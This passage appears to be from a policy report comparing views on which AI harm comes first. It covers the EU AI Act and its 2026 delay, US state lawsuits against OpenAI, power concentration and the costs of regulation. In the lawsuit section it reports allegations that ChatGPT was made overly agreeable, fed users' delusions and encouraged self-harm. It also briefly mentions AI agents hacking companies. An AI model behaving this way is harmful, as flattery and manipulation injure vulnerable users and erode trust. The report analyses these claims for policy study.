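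Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its maker intends for it. Software sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk, but similar software sold for sorting customers' emails isn't. AI that serves as a safety part of a product such as a surgical robot is also high-risk if that product already needs an independent inspection.

The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep records, make human oversight possible and meet standards of accuracy and security. The maker also has to show that the system complies before selling it. For most uses in Annex III, the maker does this check itself and enters the system in a public EU database. The Commission left the check to makers because expertise in auditing AI was only just building up. For AI inside a regulated product, the independent inspector who checks the product also checks the AI.

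The Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4% of the price. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, and a business using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

It also left itself a way to correct the list by adding new uses, but only in areas the law already named. It could therefore easily add an unlisted hiring tool that caused harm, but covering a harmful product of a kind nobody had thought about would require new legislation.

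### General-purpose models after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the proposal, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text. A chatbot that writes essays, computer code and medical advice has no single intended purpose, so a law based on intended purposes was hard to apply to it. The version negotiators agreed in December 2023 added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products.

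Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the whole Act and marks the latest changes. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

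In this chapter, the model itself triggers the duties, so they start before anybody has chosen a use for it. In effect, the legislators added a second forecast, that some harms could start with the model and spread through every product built on it. The table shows how the two parts fit together after the 2026 amendment.

| Part of the Act | Examples | Main duties | Applies from | Reporting of serious incidents |
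|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or in schools; nudifiers | Nobody may sell or use these systems for the banned purposes | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for nudifiers | No separate duty |
| High risk, stand-alone | Software for hiring, credit scoring or marking exams | Risk management, data quality, records, human oversight, a check before sale | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Within 15 days; 10 days after a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
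| High risk, inside regulated products | AI in robot-assisted surgery | Largely the same, with an independent inspection where product law requires one | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Same deadlines, but narrower for medical devices |
| Limited risk | Chatbots; AI-generated media | Tell people that they are dealing with AI; mark generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by generators already on sale | None |
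| Minimal risk | Most other software | None | n/a | None |
| General-purpose models | The models behind chatbots | Documentation; testing and risk reduction for the most powerful | 2 August 2025 | "Without undue delay", for the most powerful only |

The main duties for the uses on the Commission's original list now apply from December 2027, more than two years after those for the models that legislators added late. The gap largely reflects the time needed to prepare, and doesn't mean Europeans now expect discrimination in hiring to arrive after harm from chatbots. Only a few companies make the largest models, while the high-risk rules cover a great many makers and need technical standards, inspectors and national authorities.

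### What makers must report

A rule that assumes accidents come first needs a way for regulators to learn from them. Under the Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A single death is enough, which is a far lower threshold than in California's SB 53. Because breaches of fundamental rights law are included, unlawful discrimination can count as an incident even if nobody is physically hurt.

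Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the maker must report an incident to the authority in the country where it happened, as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines in the table run from the day the maker, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. A maker that is short of time can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate and correct the fault, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to act, and national authorities pass every report to the Commission. Makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights under this article. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's AI Office receives the reports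 on systems it supervises.

The first aim stated in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. This seems well suited to injuries, because a surgeon will notice if a surgical robot cuts in the wrong place. It is much less suited to discrimination against a job applicant, since the reporting period starts only when somebody becomes aware of the harm, and the applicant doesn't know why they were rejected. Even if the maker finds a skewed result in its data, it has to judge whether that breaks the law, which courts often take years to settle. So authorities may receive many reports about physical accidents and few about discrimination, although discrimination was a large part of the reason for the list.

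Timing weakens the duty further. When the Commission issued the draft, it said the reporting rules would apply from August 2026, and that summer's amendment did not directly change the date. But the duty falls on makers of high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the section of the Act that determines which systems are high-risk. On a plain reading, almost nobody has to report under Article 73 until December 2027, so the EU will lack the main evidence it could have used to test its forecast.

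### The 2026 postponement

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July. In it, legislators gave two reasons for the delay. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that show companies how to comply, and member states were late setting up their authorities and inspection systems. Legislators thought the added costs of keeping the original date would be unjustified. They also wrote that the compliance burden had turned out "heavier than expected", which suggests that the 2021 estimates were too low, or at least assumed that the standards would be ready.

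The record supports the official account. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems are high-risk, with practical examples, and Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines* reported that it hadn't done so. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that draft guidelines came out at about the same time as the amendment, days before the duties would have begun. Guidance on reporting serious incidents was due by 2 August 2025 but was published, as a draft, on 26 September, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). A company trying to obey the law would have had trouble finding out what it required.

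Politicians had a second motive, a worry about lost benefits. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the amendment through the European Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and spoke of cutting red tape so that technology companies would stay in Europe. Her colleague Michael McNamara described the amendment as a way to give companies legal certainty while keeping the Act's structure intact.

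Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission had proposed a different delay, with the duties beginning six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states' governments chose fixed dates instead. Under the Commission's version, slow work on standards would have kept postponing the protection. Fixed dates avoid this, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027 between enforcing unclear rules and moving the date.

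Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, is more critical. She thinks the Act overregulates and places excessive requirements on high-risk systems, and she finds the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave the EU more time. This seems a little harsh, since the amendment did narrow some duties. An AI feature that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component of a product unless its failure would endanger someone, and machinery makers will mostly follow their own sector's rules. But she is right that the main structure survived, since legislators kept nearly the whole list of harms and changed their estimate of how long preparation would take.

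Anyone who thinks faulty products come first has more reason to object to the exemption for older systems. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market before the start date unless its maker significantly changes the design, and the maker can keep selling new copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission justified the list by pointing to risks that had "already materialised", but the duties will reach the systems behind those risks last. The exemption may matter less in practice, because companies update software often and some updates will count as a significant change. Still, it gives the maker of an old and unfair system a reason to avoid changing it.

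Victims have some protection in the meantime, because European data protection and anti-discrimination law already apply to automated decisions. The Commission designed the Act to add to those laws. The delay mostly postpones a duty they lack, which would require makers to look for faults that nobody has complained about.

### Chatbots, delusion and self-harm

The most serious faults that people now allege in an AI product are in chatbots, which the 2021 list left out. The Commission's proposal gave chatbots only "minimum transparency obligations", and the final Act treats them in much the same way. Their makers must tell people that they are talking to a machine, so that nobody mistakes a chatbot for a person. But people who open ChatGPT generally know what it is, and the harm alleged in American courts happened to people who kept talking to it anyway.

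In 2021 the Commission proposed to ban AI that manipulates people by subliminal means or exploits vulnerable groups such as children. It thought that data protection, consumer protection and digital services law could cover other manipulation of adults. American prosecutors have since turned to consumer protection law, though against a product that nobody had in mind in 2021.

Private lawsuits came before the states' cases. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), which represents plaintiffs, announced seven suits it had filed in California with the Tech Justice Law Project. They allege that OpenAI rushed out its GPT-4o model without proper testing and that ChatGPT manipulated users emotionally, fed their delusions and in some cases contributed to suicides. A month later 42 state attorneys general wrote to the main chatbot companies to demand stronger safeguards and more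 rigorous testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. In March 2026 a 49-year-old woman from Pennsylvania sued OpenAI, alleging that long conversations with ChatGPT had led to severe psychiatric problems, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*.

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, the first state to do so. It accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* also reports claims that ChatGPT causes addiction and cognitive harm, and collects data from minors without meaningful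 parental oversight.

Eight more states filed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states used the same lawyers and that large parts of the complaints are identical, so the eight suits are closer to one argument made in eight courts than to eight separate findings. Texas also sued that month over harmful advice and a product it calls addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

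The eight states describe what a product-safety regulator would call a design defect. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI made ChatGPT too agreeable and had it imitate human compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. The states say that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it discouraged some teenagers from confiding in their parents, the authorities or friends.

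These claims describe different kinds of harm. A person whose delusion grows over weeks of agreeable conversation with a chatbot is the victim of an accident, because nobody intended the harm. The complaint from the Florida Attorney General's Office also alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, which would be misuse. If OpenAI knew of the danger and hid it, as Florida claims, its conduct would be closer to recklessness than to an honest mistake. One complaint can include all of these claims, but anyone working out which kind of harm came first has to separate them.

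*Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI*, from Radio Royal, quotes OpenAI's response that ChatGPT is "a general-purpose tool" that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes. The company said its models had repeatedly encouraged the individuals concerned to seek real-world help, including from mental health professionals, and that it had co-operated with the police. It gave its fullest reply in October, which Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. OpenAI said that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that those under 18 need a parent's permission, and that the version for teenagers has safeguards against content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend under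 15 minutes a day on it on average.

The averages don't answer the complaint, because the lawsuits concern the few people who talk to a chatbot for hours. An average of 15 minutes is compatible with some users doing so every night, and people who use ChatGPT for homework may also use it for company. OpenAI's point about hundreds of millions of users is stronger. With that many users, some will be in a mental health crisis in any given week whatever the chatbot does, so a list of tragic cases can't by itself show that ChatGPT made them more common. To show that, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without the chatbot, or look closely at the conversations. Courts can examine the conversations because they can order a company to hand over records.

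The product has also changed since most of the events in question. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the alleged events may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections on suicide and sexual conversations. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. In October, Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended and urged OpenAI to limit the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe one.

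Some of the claims go well beyond conversations. The October suits also mention AI agents that hacked other companies, and Idaho alleges a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse". A few of the demands would stop OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it first shows that the models are aligned with human values. California also sued on 16 November, and its attorney general accused the company of having "endangered the public", in the words of ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes claims about deceptive safety statements and the development of models that could put people at risk. Within a year of SB 53 taking effect, California was also using public nuisance, a much older idea from general law.

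Consumer protection law has one clear advantage over a list like Annex III. It applies to misleading claims and unfair practices, so nobody in Florida or Iowa had to predict that a chatbot might feed a delusion. But it is slow, and the first state sued three and a half years after ChatGPT came out. It also deals with one company at a time. In August, Meta settled with nearly every state over teenagers' addiction to social media, agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Those measures did not bind Meta's rivals, and Meta quickly urged them to follow. OpenAI is now similarly asking the states to work with it on rules for the whole AI industry.

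## The view that concentration of power comes first

OpenAI's offer to help the states write rules for its own industry would worry people who expect concentration of power to come first. A company that helps write a rule can steer it towards requirements that it can afford and smaller rivals can't. No single incident would injure anyone, but the company would end up with fewer competitors and more influence over the next rule.

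People who hold this view mostly claim that concentration of power is already under way and will be the first harm that society can't undo, not that it will cause the first disaster. After a cyberattack, voters can still demand a law and courts can still award damages, but concentration weakens the people who would correct the harm. A company rich enough to shape legislation can block the law that would limit it, and a government that no longer depends on its citizens has little reason to give power back. On this view, society should act before any disaster, while the shift still looks like ordinary business success.

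A shift in power like this is easy to miss because there is no single incident to record. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explores how concentrated power could combine with other harms, such as disinformation, and do more damage than each would alone. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists power centralisation among the five risks its expert panel expects to do the most severe harm.

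### How a lead in AI could grow

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, sets out the economic argument in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), drawing on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra. A developer has to pay for data, research and computing power before it has any customers. Serving each additional customer then costs far less, so the developer with the most customers can spread its costs most widely and spend more on the next model. A better model attracts more customers, whose use can supply more data.

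Barr adds that AI is a tool for developing AI, so the company with the best model may also improve the fastest. Other businesses without access to the best systems would fall behind because their productivity would grow more slowly. Barr calls this a possible scenario and does not predict it. In the opposite scenario, competition makes AI a cheap commodity and start-ups can use the same systems as large firms.

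*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the argument to whole countries. It points out that a small lead can become a large one even if every country follows the same growth curve. Suppose one country is two years ahead of another. If both economies double every sixteen years, the leader always stays about 9% larger. If growth instead speeds up, so that successive doublings take sixteen, eight, four and two years, the leader still starts out about 9% larger. But by the time the follower is about to begin the two-year doubling, the leader has just finished it and is twice as large. The leader could then use its temporary advantage to seize sources of power that nobody has yet exploited, and so become permanently dominant.

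That conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that growth will keep accelerating and that followers cannot catch up by copying the leader or buying its technology. Neither is certain, and no modern economy has grown like this.

### Who controls chips, cloud services and models

Control over AI's inputs is more settled than control over the models. Estimates of Nvidia's share of AI chip sales in 2024 and 2025 generally ranged from about 80% to 90%, although sales figures leave out chips that companies such as Google design for their own data centres. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, put Amazon, Microsoft and Google at a little over 60% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. The same three companies had at least as large a share in 2022, so AI didn't create that concentration.

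The leading model developer has changed more often. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of businesses' spending on language models fell from half in 2023 to 27% in 2025, by which time Anthropic led with 40%. After a drop that large in two years, OpenAI doesn't look entrenched. But the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rose from 69% to 88% over the same period, so the fierce competition was increasingly among three companies. The estimates come from an interested party, leave out consumers, and could quickly become outdated.

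More recently, in a speech at Yale in November 2026, Barr said that competition among AI companies had so far kept access relatively broad, according to IANS's *US* (2026).

### Income moving from workers to owners

Even a competitive AI industry could shift income away from workers. When a business pays for an AI service instead of hiring someone, the money that would have paid a wage goes to the companies that own the model, the chips and the data centre. Their shareholders tend to be wealthy already. Barr notes that the top tenth of American households hold 59% of the country's wealth, while the bottom half hold less than 3%. Owners can reinvest what they earn, so the gap compounds.

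*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds two reasons why the shift could speed up. Employers must pay payroll contributions for human workers and follow rules on their wages and safety, but they have few equivalent obligations when they use AI systems. Once people expect AI to take over a task, companies and students also have less reason to invest in learning it, which makes AI more likely to take it over.

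Workers' pay can rise while their share of output falls. If output rises from 100 to 150 and pay rises from 60 to 75, workers earn 25% more, but their share drops from 60% to 50%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less say in what the economy produces.

The US labour share, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) measures as the percentage of output that goes to workers as compensation, fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. In the second quarter it fell to 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hourly pay after inflation also fell by 0.1% over the year, so the decline isn't only a matter of pay growing more slowly than output.

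Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that, by a second official measure, pay and benefits fell below half of gross domestic income, putting 2026 on track to be the first such year since 1929. This measure covers the whole economy, while the labour share covers businesses outside farming, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest a drop of three points in three months.

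### How much of the fall is due to AI

Most of the fall in the labour share happened before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The share held between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to Phillips. AI could therefore explain part of the last few points of decline, but not the larger, earlier drop.

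Even the recent decline in the labor share has possible causes other than AI. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) finds that it resembles earlier periods in how it follows the business cycle and in how activity moves between firms. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind record profit margins largely predate the AI boom. Daco credits a decade of ordinary automation, tighter hiring and capital spending.

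Some of the fall in the labour share comes from bookkeeping. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein describes research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on doctors, lawyers and other professionals who own the firms they work in. Tax changes gave these people a reason to take their earnings as profit instead of salary, though the money still went to the same people. Zidar and Zwick conclude that this relabelling accounts for about a third of the fall.

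S&P Global (2026) argues, by contrast, that technological change, and AI in particular, has been a leading contributor since the pandemic. One economist it quotes says that companies are spending heavily on data centres whose returns go largely to shareholders, and another says that AI lets firms delay hiring. Roytburg notes that net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in mid-2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. But this spending lowers the share of output paid in wages only if the computers replace workers or earn unusually large profits. In July, Barr found little evidence of economy-wide job losses, but some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to enter certain occupations.

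The record low therefore doesn't show that AI has begun to concentrate income, though it does mean that AI is arriving when workers are already in a weak position. Daco also warns that the labour share could fall below 50%.

### Power that needs fewer people

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need keeps governments responsive as much as voting does. A state that relies on income tax needs productive citizens, so it has reason to pay for schools. States also need soldiers and police officers, who may refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and officials, who can leak documents or resign.

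If AI does most of the work, citizens' checks on government weaken one at a time. Tax revenue comes from the profits of AI companies, so the government loses less by neglecting its citizens. With automated surveillance and weapons, it relies on fewer people who could refuse an order, and better prediction lets it stop a protest before it grows. Elections might continue throughout. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which rely on revenue such as oil money and tend to be less accountable to the public because they hardly tax it.

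Nobody has to plan this. Each company automates to keep up with its competitors, and each government automates to keep up with its rivals. Companies that profit then spend some of the money lobbying for rules that let them automate more. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a faster and more deliberate route. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might reveal the plot. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, an AI company's executive and a few trusted researchers use their unrestricted access to an unreleased model to gather power for themselves. A rule that takes effect only on release would never apply to them. Because the plotters intend the harm, such a coup would also be misuse, so whether misuse or concentration of power arrives first depends partly on which label the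 analyst chooses.

Boaz Barak worries that an elected government could also lose the check of human refusal. In his Windows on Theory essay, he imagines a tax agency staffed by AI systems that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign if their superiors told them to go after political opponents. He would give legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens capable AI to monitor the government. He doesn't want AI itself to act as a whistleblower, since that would let model makers decide when a government deserves to be disobeyed.

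Barak is less worried about a permanent economic underclass, because he expects voters to force a response if AI hurts most of them. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic, because they expect economic power to bring political influence. Who is right depends on whether voters react before AI's owners gain enough influence to stop them. Past experience can't settle that, because no government has yet been able to do without its citizens' work.

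This weakens the claim that concentration comes first. Governments know how to use competition law and taxes to change the parts already under way, such as market share and the division of income. The part that would be hardest to reverse needs AI that can replace most workers, officials and soldiers, and Barr's evidence suggests that the economy is nowhere near that. Supporters can answer that each stage funds the next, so the early, reversible stage is the only good time to act. That is a sound argument for preparing now, but it doesn't show that a hard-to-reverse loss of power will arrive before a hard-to-reverse misuse, such as the release of an engineered pathogen.

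### Rules that assume concentration comes early

None of the AI statutes described so far defines concentration of power as a harm. California's SB 53 deals with the problem indirectly by setting up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would widen access to the computing power AI research needs.

The EU AI Act comes a little closer, because officials can consider a general-purpose model's reach in the European market when they decide whether it poses systemic risk. They presume that the reach is high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But the Act treats reach only as a reason to worry about a model's faults, so a dominant company with a safe model could satisfy every duty the Act imposes.

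Competition law carries the assumption more plainly, although most of it is older than generative AI. The EU's Digital Markets Act took effect in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that stand between businesses and their customers. The Commission presumes that a company is one if it meets these conditions:

- It has annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU, or a market value of at least €75 billion.
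- One of its listed services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- It has held that position for three years.

Regulators don't have to prove that a gatekeeper has harmed anybody before the duties apply. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of competing sellers, which critics accused Naver, Coupang and Amazon India of doing. The Act is therefore based on the assumption that very large size will lead to harm and that waiting for proof would take too long.

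The Act's weak point is its list of services, which includes search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing but has no separate category for AI models. The Act therefore applies to AI mainly when a gatekeeper builds it into a listed service. Even cloud computing, listed from the start, has been hard to cover. The Commission did not begin investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count until November 2025. Counting users works well for a consumer app, but a cloud provider can have great power over AI developers with far fewer customers.

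Regulators can use ordinary competition law against any dominant company, but usually only after it has done something wrong. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a case against Meta, whose new terms would keep rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp's tools for businesses. The worry is that a company with a dominant messaging app could choose which assistants its users can reach while the market for assistants is still open.

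The American case against Google shows how long such cases take. The Justice Department sued over Google's dominance in search in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and in September 2025 he barred it from exclusive distribution deals. He extended the ban to Google's Gemini assistant so that the company couldn't repeat the tactic with AI, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. The order came almost five years after the lawsuit, and by then AI, which hardly featured in the original complaint, had become a central part of the case.

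Merger review happens before any harm, but it applies when control of a company changes, and AI companies have often formed partnerships instead of merging. In 2024 the European Commission concluded that Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI hadn't given Microsoft lasting control of the company, so the merger rules didn't apply. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that such partnerships could limit other developers' access to computing power and make it costly for the AI developer in the partnership to change cloud provider.

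Competition authorities also have no power over much of what people in this camp fear. They can stop a company from abusing its market position, but they can't require that more of a country's income go to wages or that an army keep human soldiers.

### Falling prices, open models and new competitors

Critics of this view expect AI to spread power more widely because prices fall, developers publish models that anyone can download, and new companies overtake old ones, as Anthropic did with business customers. Roytburg notes that in the 1990s a few companies made the early gains from the internet, but cheaper software soon raised productivity across the economy, and wages followed. An experiment that Barr describes also supports the critics' view. College-educated professionals finished writing tasks 40% faster with AI, and the people who had done worst without it improved the most.

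Barr also explains why low prices may not be enough. Competition lowers costs and spreads access, but how the gains are divided still depends on labour and capital markets. If many companies sold an excellent, cheap substitute for office workers, no AI company would be dominant, but wages could still fall. Falling prices therefore reduce the concern about monopoly much more than the concern about labour's share of income.

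Open-weight models are a stronger safeguard against monopoly, because their developers can't later withdraw the copies people have downloaded. As Uren argued when discussing Claude Mythos Preview, they have also been closing the gap with the best restricted models. But their users still need chips and data centres, the most concentrated part of the industry. Large companies also train many of the best open models and could stop publishing new ones. Wider access helps attackers too, so people who fear misuse may want to restrict the models that people who fear concentration want to protect.

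### Safety rules and large companies

Another objection is that rules against misuse and accidents will cause concentration. Compliance often has a fixed cost. If documents and checks for one product cost €10,000, that adds €10 per copy for a company that sells a thousand copies, but €5,000 per customer for a start-up with two.

The clearest evidence comes from privacy law. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology vendors for their EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of that year but lasted among advertising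 vendors, which regulators had scrutinised most. A rule can therefore favour large companies even when its drafters did not intend it, though the effect may not last.

Besides costs, Barak is concerned about measures that reduce competition among AI providers or reserve advanced models for a select few, and he wants safety restrictions to address specific, measurable risks. He works at OpenAI, which would benefit from lighter rules, but his concern is reasonable. Project Glasswing's early access to Claude Mythos Preview was sensible protection against attackers, but it also gave the organisations on the list an advantage.

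Careful drafting can avoid much of this. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply their most extensive duties only to the largest developers, so start-ups don't pay to comply with them. The EU AI Act exempts many open models from some documentation duties and limits fines for small firms. MIT's researchers add that binding rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage that safety measures create, a problem Anthropic cited when it rewrote its framework.

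Rules that require only the largest developers to publish and report information are unlikely to protect those developers from competition. A licence that every developer needed before training a model would be much more likely to do so, especially if the biggest companies advised on the conditions.

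## The view that lost benefits come first

A licence strict enough to shield the biggest developers from competition would also keep some useful products off the market. Some people think this harm arrives first and is the easiest to overlook. For example, a start-up might plan to sell X-ray software to clinics that have no radiologist. Its lawyers work out the cost of complying with a new AI law, its investors withdraw, and the company closes. A patient whose tumour the software would have caught is diagnosed a year late. Nobody files an incident report, because such delays are common at that clinic and, as far as it knows, nothing unusual happened.

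On this view, lost benefits can come first because misuse and accidents need a working system, while a rule can deprive people of benefits on the day it takes effect, or sooner if investors react to the draft. Officials also have reason to be too cautious, because they may have to answer in public for a dangerous product they let through but will seldom hear from the people a blocked product would have helped, who don't know who they are. Economists have made the same complaint about drug approval for decades.

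Italy's block on ChatGPT is an early example of the lost benefits this view describes. The first large-scale harm of this kind is harder to show, because it would be the sum of many small losses that somebody has to estimate. The view is weakest on harm that is hard to reverse, because a legislature can usually repeal a bad rule, although an industry that has settled elsewhere may not come back.

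### Howell on risk and uncertainty

Bronwyn Howell studies regulation at Victoria University of Wellington and writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), Howell separates risk from uncertainty. A car insurer deals with risk, since it knows how cars crash and has decades of claims to show how often. Under uncertainty, nobody can list the possible outcomes or estimate how likely they are. Howell thinks generative AI falls under uncertainty because it keeps changing and people use it inside social systems that are poorly understood.

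According to AEI, the EU AI Act and the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology use the same standard procedure. A company identifies the risks, analyses and ranks them, treats them and monitors the result. If the company doesn't think of a harm in the first step, it won't rank or treat it later.

In the interview *Regulating AI*, Pethokoukis and Howell (2024) discuss why the method works better for medicines than for AI. The people at risk from a drug are the ones who take it, and trials can establish a safe dose. The developer of an AI model may not know who will build on it or for what. Rules written without knowing this can block harmless uses and miss dangerous ones, while giving the public a false sense of security. Howell prefers rules for particular uses, ways to compensate people after harm, and insurance.

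Howell's favourite example is the British Locomotives Act of 1865, which AEI covers at more length in *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025). The law required someone to walk at least sixty yards ahead of a self-propelled vehicle with a red flag. AEI argues that it failed in three ways. It denied the public the benefit of faster travel. It addressed the old danger of runaway horses, which engines hardly posed. It also taught people to watch for the flag, which left them unprepared for fast vehicles when Parliament repealed the law in 1896. AEI gives no casualty figures for the last claim. The first is easy to overstate, because Karl Benz patented his car only in 1886, so there were few cars to slow down for most of the time the law was in force.

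Events since 2021 support part of Howell's argument, since the European Commission's list of high-risk uses left out the chatbots that American states are now suing over. But the argument is much weaker for harms that people can already name. We already know that someone might want help with a biological weapon, and compensation afterwards is a poor answer to a pandemic. Howell also acknowledges that uncertainty applies to the forgone benefits as well as the harms. The case for waiting therefore needs the further premise that most mistakes will be small enough to correct.

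Politicians tend to use a simpler version, in which lawmakers should act only on evidence of harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes members of Congress who opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill, because there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom also appealed to evidence when he vetoed the bill. The paper argues that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that nobody has studied, so regulation should first produce the evidence. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which fits that advice fairly well because it mostly requires developers to publish and report information.

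### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also dislike restrictions on AI, but for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control.

They divide progress into stages, each with its own limits on speed. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations slowly rearrange themselves around them. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that came too late to be useful. Electrifying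 factories took almost forty years to raise measured productivity, because owners had to redesign the buildings first. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. That last figure is old by AI standards, but the gap between trying a tool and reorganising work around it is real.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's impacts would be gradual even if its capabilities improved quickly, so the performance of a new model is not evidence for or against their forecast. If they are right, most benefits will arrive late whatever lawmakers do, and regulation is only one of many causes of the delay. Society would also have time to respond to accidents and job losses as they appear.

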